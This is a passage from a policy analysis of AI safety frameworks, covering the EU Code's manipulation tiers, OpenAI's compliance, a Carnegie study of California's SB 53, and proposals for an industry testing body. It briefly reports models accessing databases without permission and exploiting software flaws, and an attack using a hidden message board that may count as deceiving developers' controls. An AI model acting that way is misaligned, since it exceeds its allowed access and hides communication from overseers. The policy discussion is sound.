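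OpenAI's document has a more obvious gap on manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation because it is one of the four specified risks, and the document has none. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, but the Code doesn't accept that as a substitute. The company may have set tiers in the full version of its framework, which signatories must give unredacted to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. If it has not, it is not following Measure 4.1. Members of the public can't tell from the summary whether it has.

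The Code also requires independent evaluators in most cases, while OpenAI's document says that the company "may" seek help from outside experts.

### What Carnegie found after a year of SB 53

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of California's SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. It presents the law as an answer to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence so that the government can check it and write better rules later.

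Singer and colleagues find that dangers which were hypothetical when the law passed have now been documented. Models have discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, and the researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call the law a critical first step and say more should follow. California still has to build up the bodies that can evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to settle which companies the rules cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

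The July attack shows the need for better incident information. Under SB 53, companies must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception clause would probably be the best ground for requiring a report, but lawyers could argue either way about whether a hidden message board counts as deception. A law meant to produce evidence about AI risks should clearly require a report on one of the most informative incidents so far.

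Companies have published their frameworks, but verification has so far lagged, and California is only now setting up its system for approving auditors. The study is written as a guide for the people carrying out SB 53, not as a measurement of whether the law has made any model safer. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

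### An industry body like Wall Street's

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed another way to verify companies' claims, through a US-led standards body that would test advanced models. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. By September the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

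A body of this kind could write tests faster than a legislature and pay enough to hire people who understand the models. It could also examine every company, which would make results comparable in a way that the Frontier Model Forum's shared vocabulary has not.

The obvious objection is that companies would choose their own criteria and auditors. The choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of four auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an inadequate framework. If somebody else assigns the auditor, the framework passes 10% of the time. If the company can consult all four and hire one who would approve it, the framework passes 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The choice of criteria matters more, because an auditor who applies them faithfully will not report a danger they omit.

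The comparison with FINRA partly answers the objection. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it and approves its rules. An AI body with the same legal backing could impose standards on members who disliked them. Without that backing, a company that failed the body's tests could leave.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing is a critical part of the answer but could become a "checkbox exercise". She wants agreed measurements, a duty to fix faults that testers find, and a way to tell people outside the company when a model fails. Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models. Rivals would have a motive to look hard for faults, but would probably look for the dangers already in their own frameworks.

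OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require companies to let outside evaluators into their development work. By late November, neither it nor several other federal proposals had become law.

### One template or outside judgement

On one reading, law has mainly spread the template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The Code requires capability tiers, and SB 53 requires capability thresholds. Companies that never had a framework can now start from a sample that METR (2025) put in the public domain, which draws mainly on the Code. METR warns that the sample does not reduce risks to acceptable levels, but a small firm with a deadline may copy it anyway.

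OpenAI's definitions of cyber and CBRN risk repeat whole phrases from the Code, which is clearer evidence of a common source than anything in the companies' voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's legal document also covers exactly the four risks the Code specifies. If OpenAI carried out the wide search for risks that the Code requires, it added no fifth category to the public version.

A common legal list also removes some useful disagreement. In 2025 the three leading companies treated persuasion in three different ways, and an outsider could learn something by asking why. As signatories of the Code, all three must now assess manipulation, which is an improvement if manipulation is a serious danger. But if the Code omits some other danger, all three would miss it too, unless a company's own search finds it.

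The other reading is that people who don't sell AI models now help decide which risks count. The Code made OpenAI write about manipulation again, and Andrew Maynard's 2026 paper on orphan risks also treats this as a sign of regulators' influence. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack or manipulation, but the Code requires the company to set tiers for both. A company must also justify its accepted risks to the AI Office, which has no stake in the launch.

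European law has widened the list of dangers companies must consider but kept the template's method, so companies still describe each danger as a set of capabilities and set the tiers themselves. California has changed the template less. It makes companies keep their promises but lets them decide what to promise, and its own advisers now consider that inadequate. On 18 November 2026 they recommended that the state set minimum standards for every developer, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposal, independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

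Those are recommendations, and the governor who asked for them vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Europe already has a rule, and outsiders could see whether it is enforced. OpenAI will have to say what finding would make it act if the AI Office insists on measurable tiers for manipulation. If the office instead accepts the label "exploratory" indefinitely, a company can comply by naming a danger without setting a threshold.
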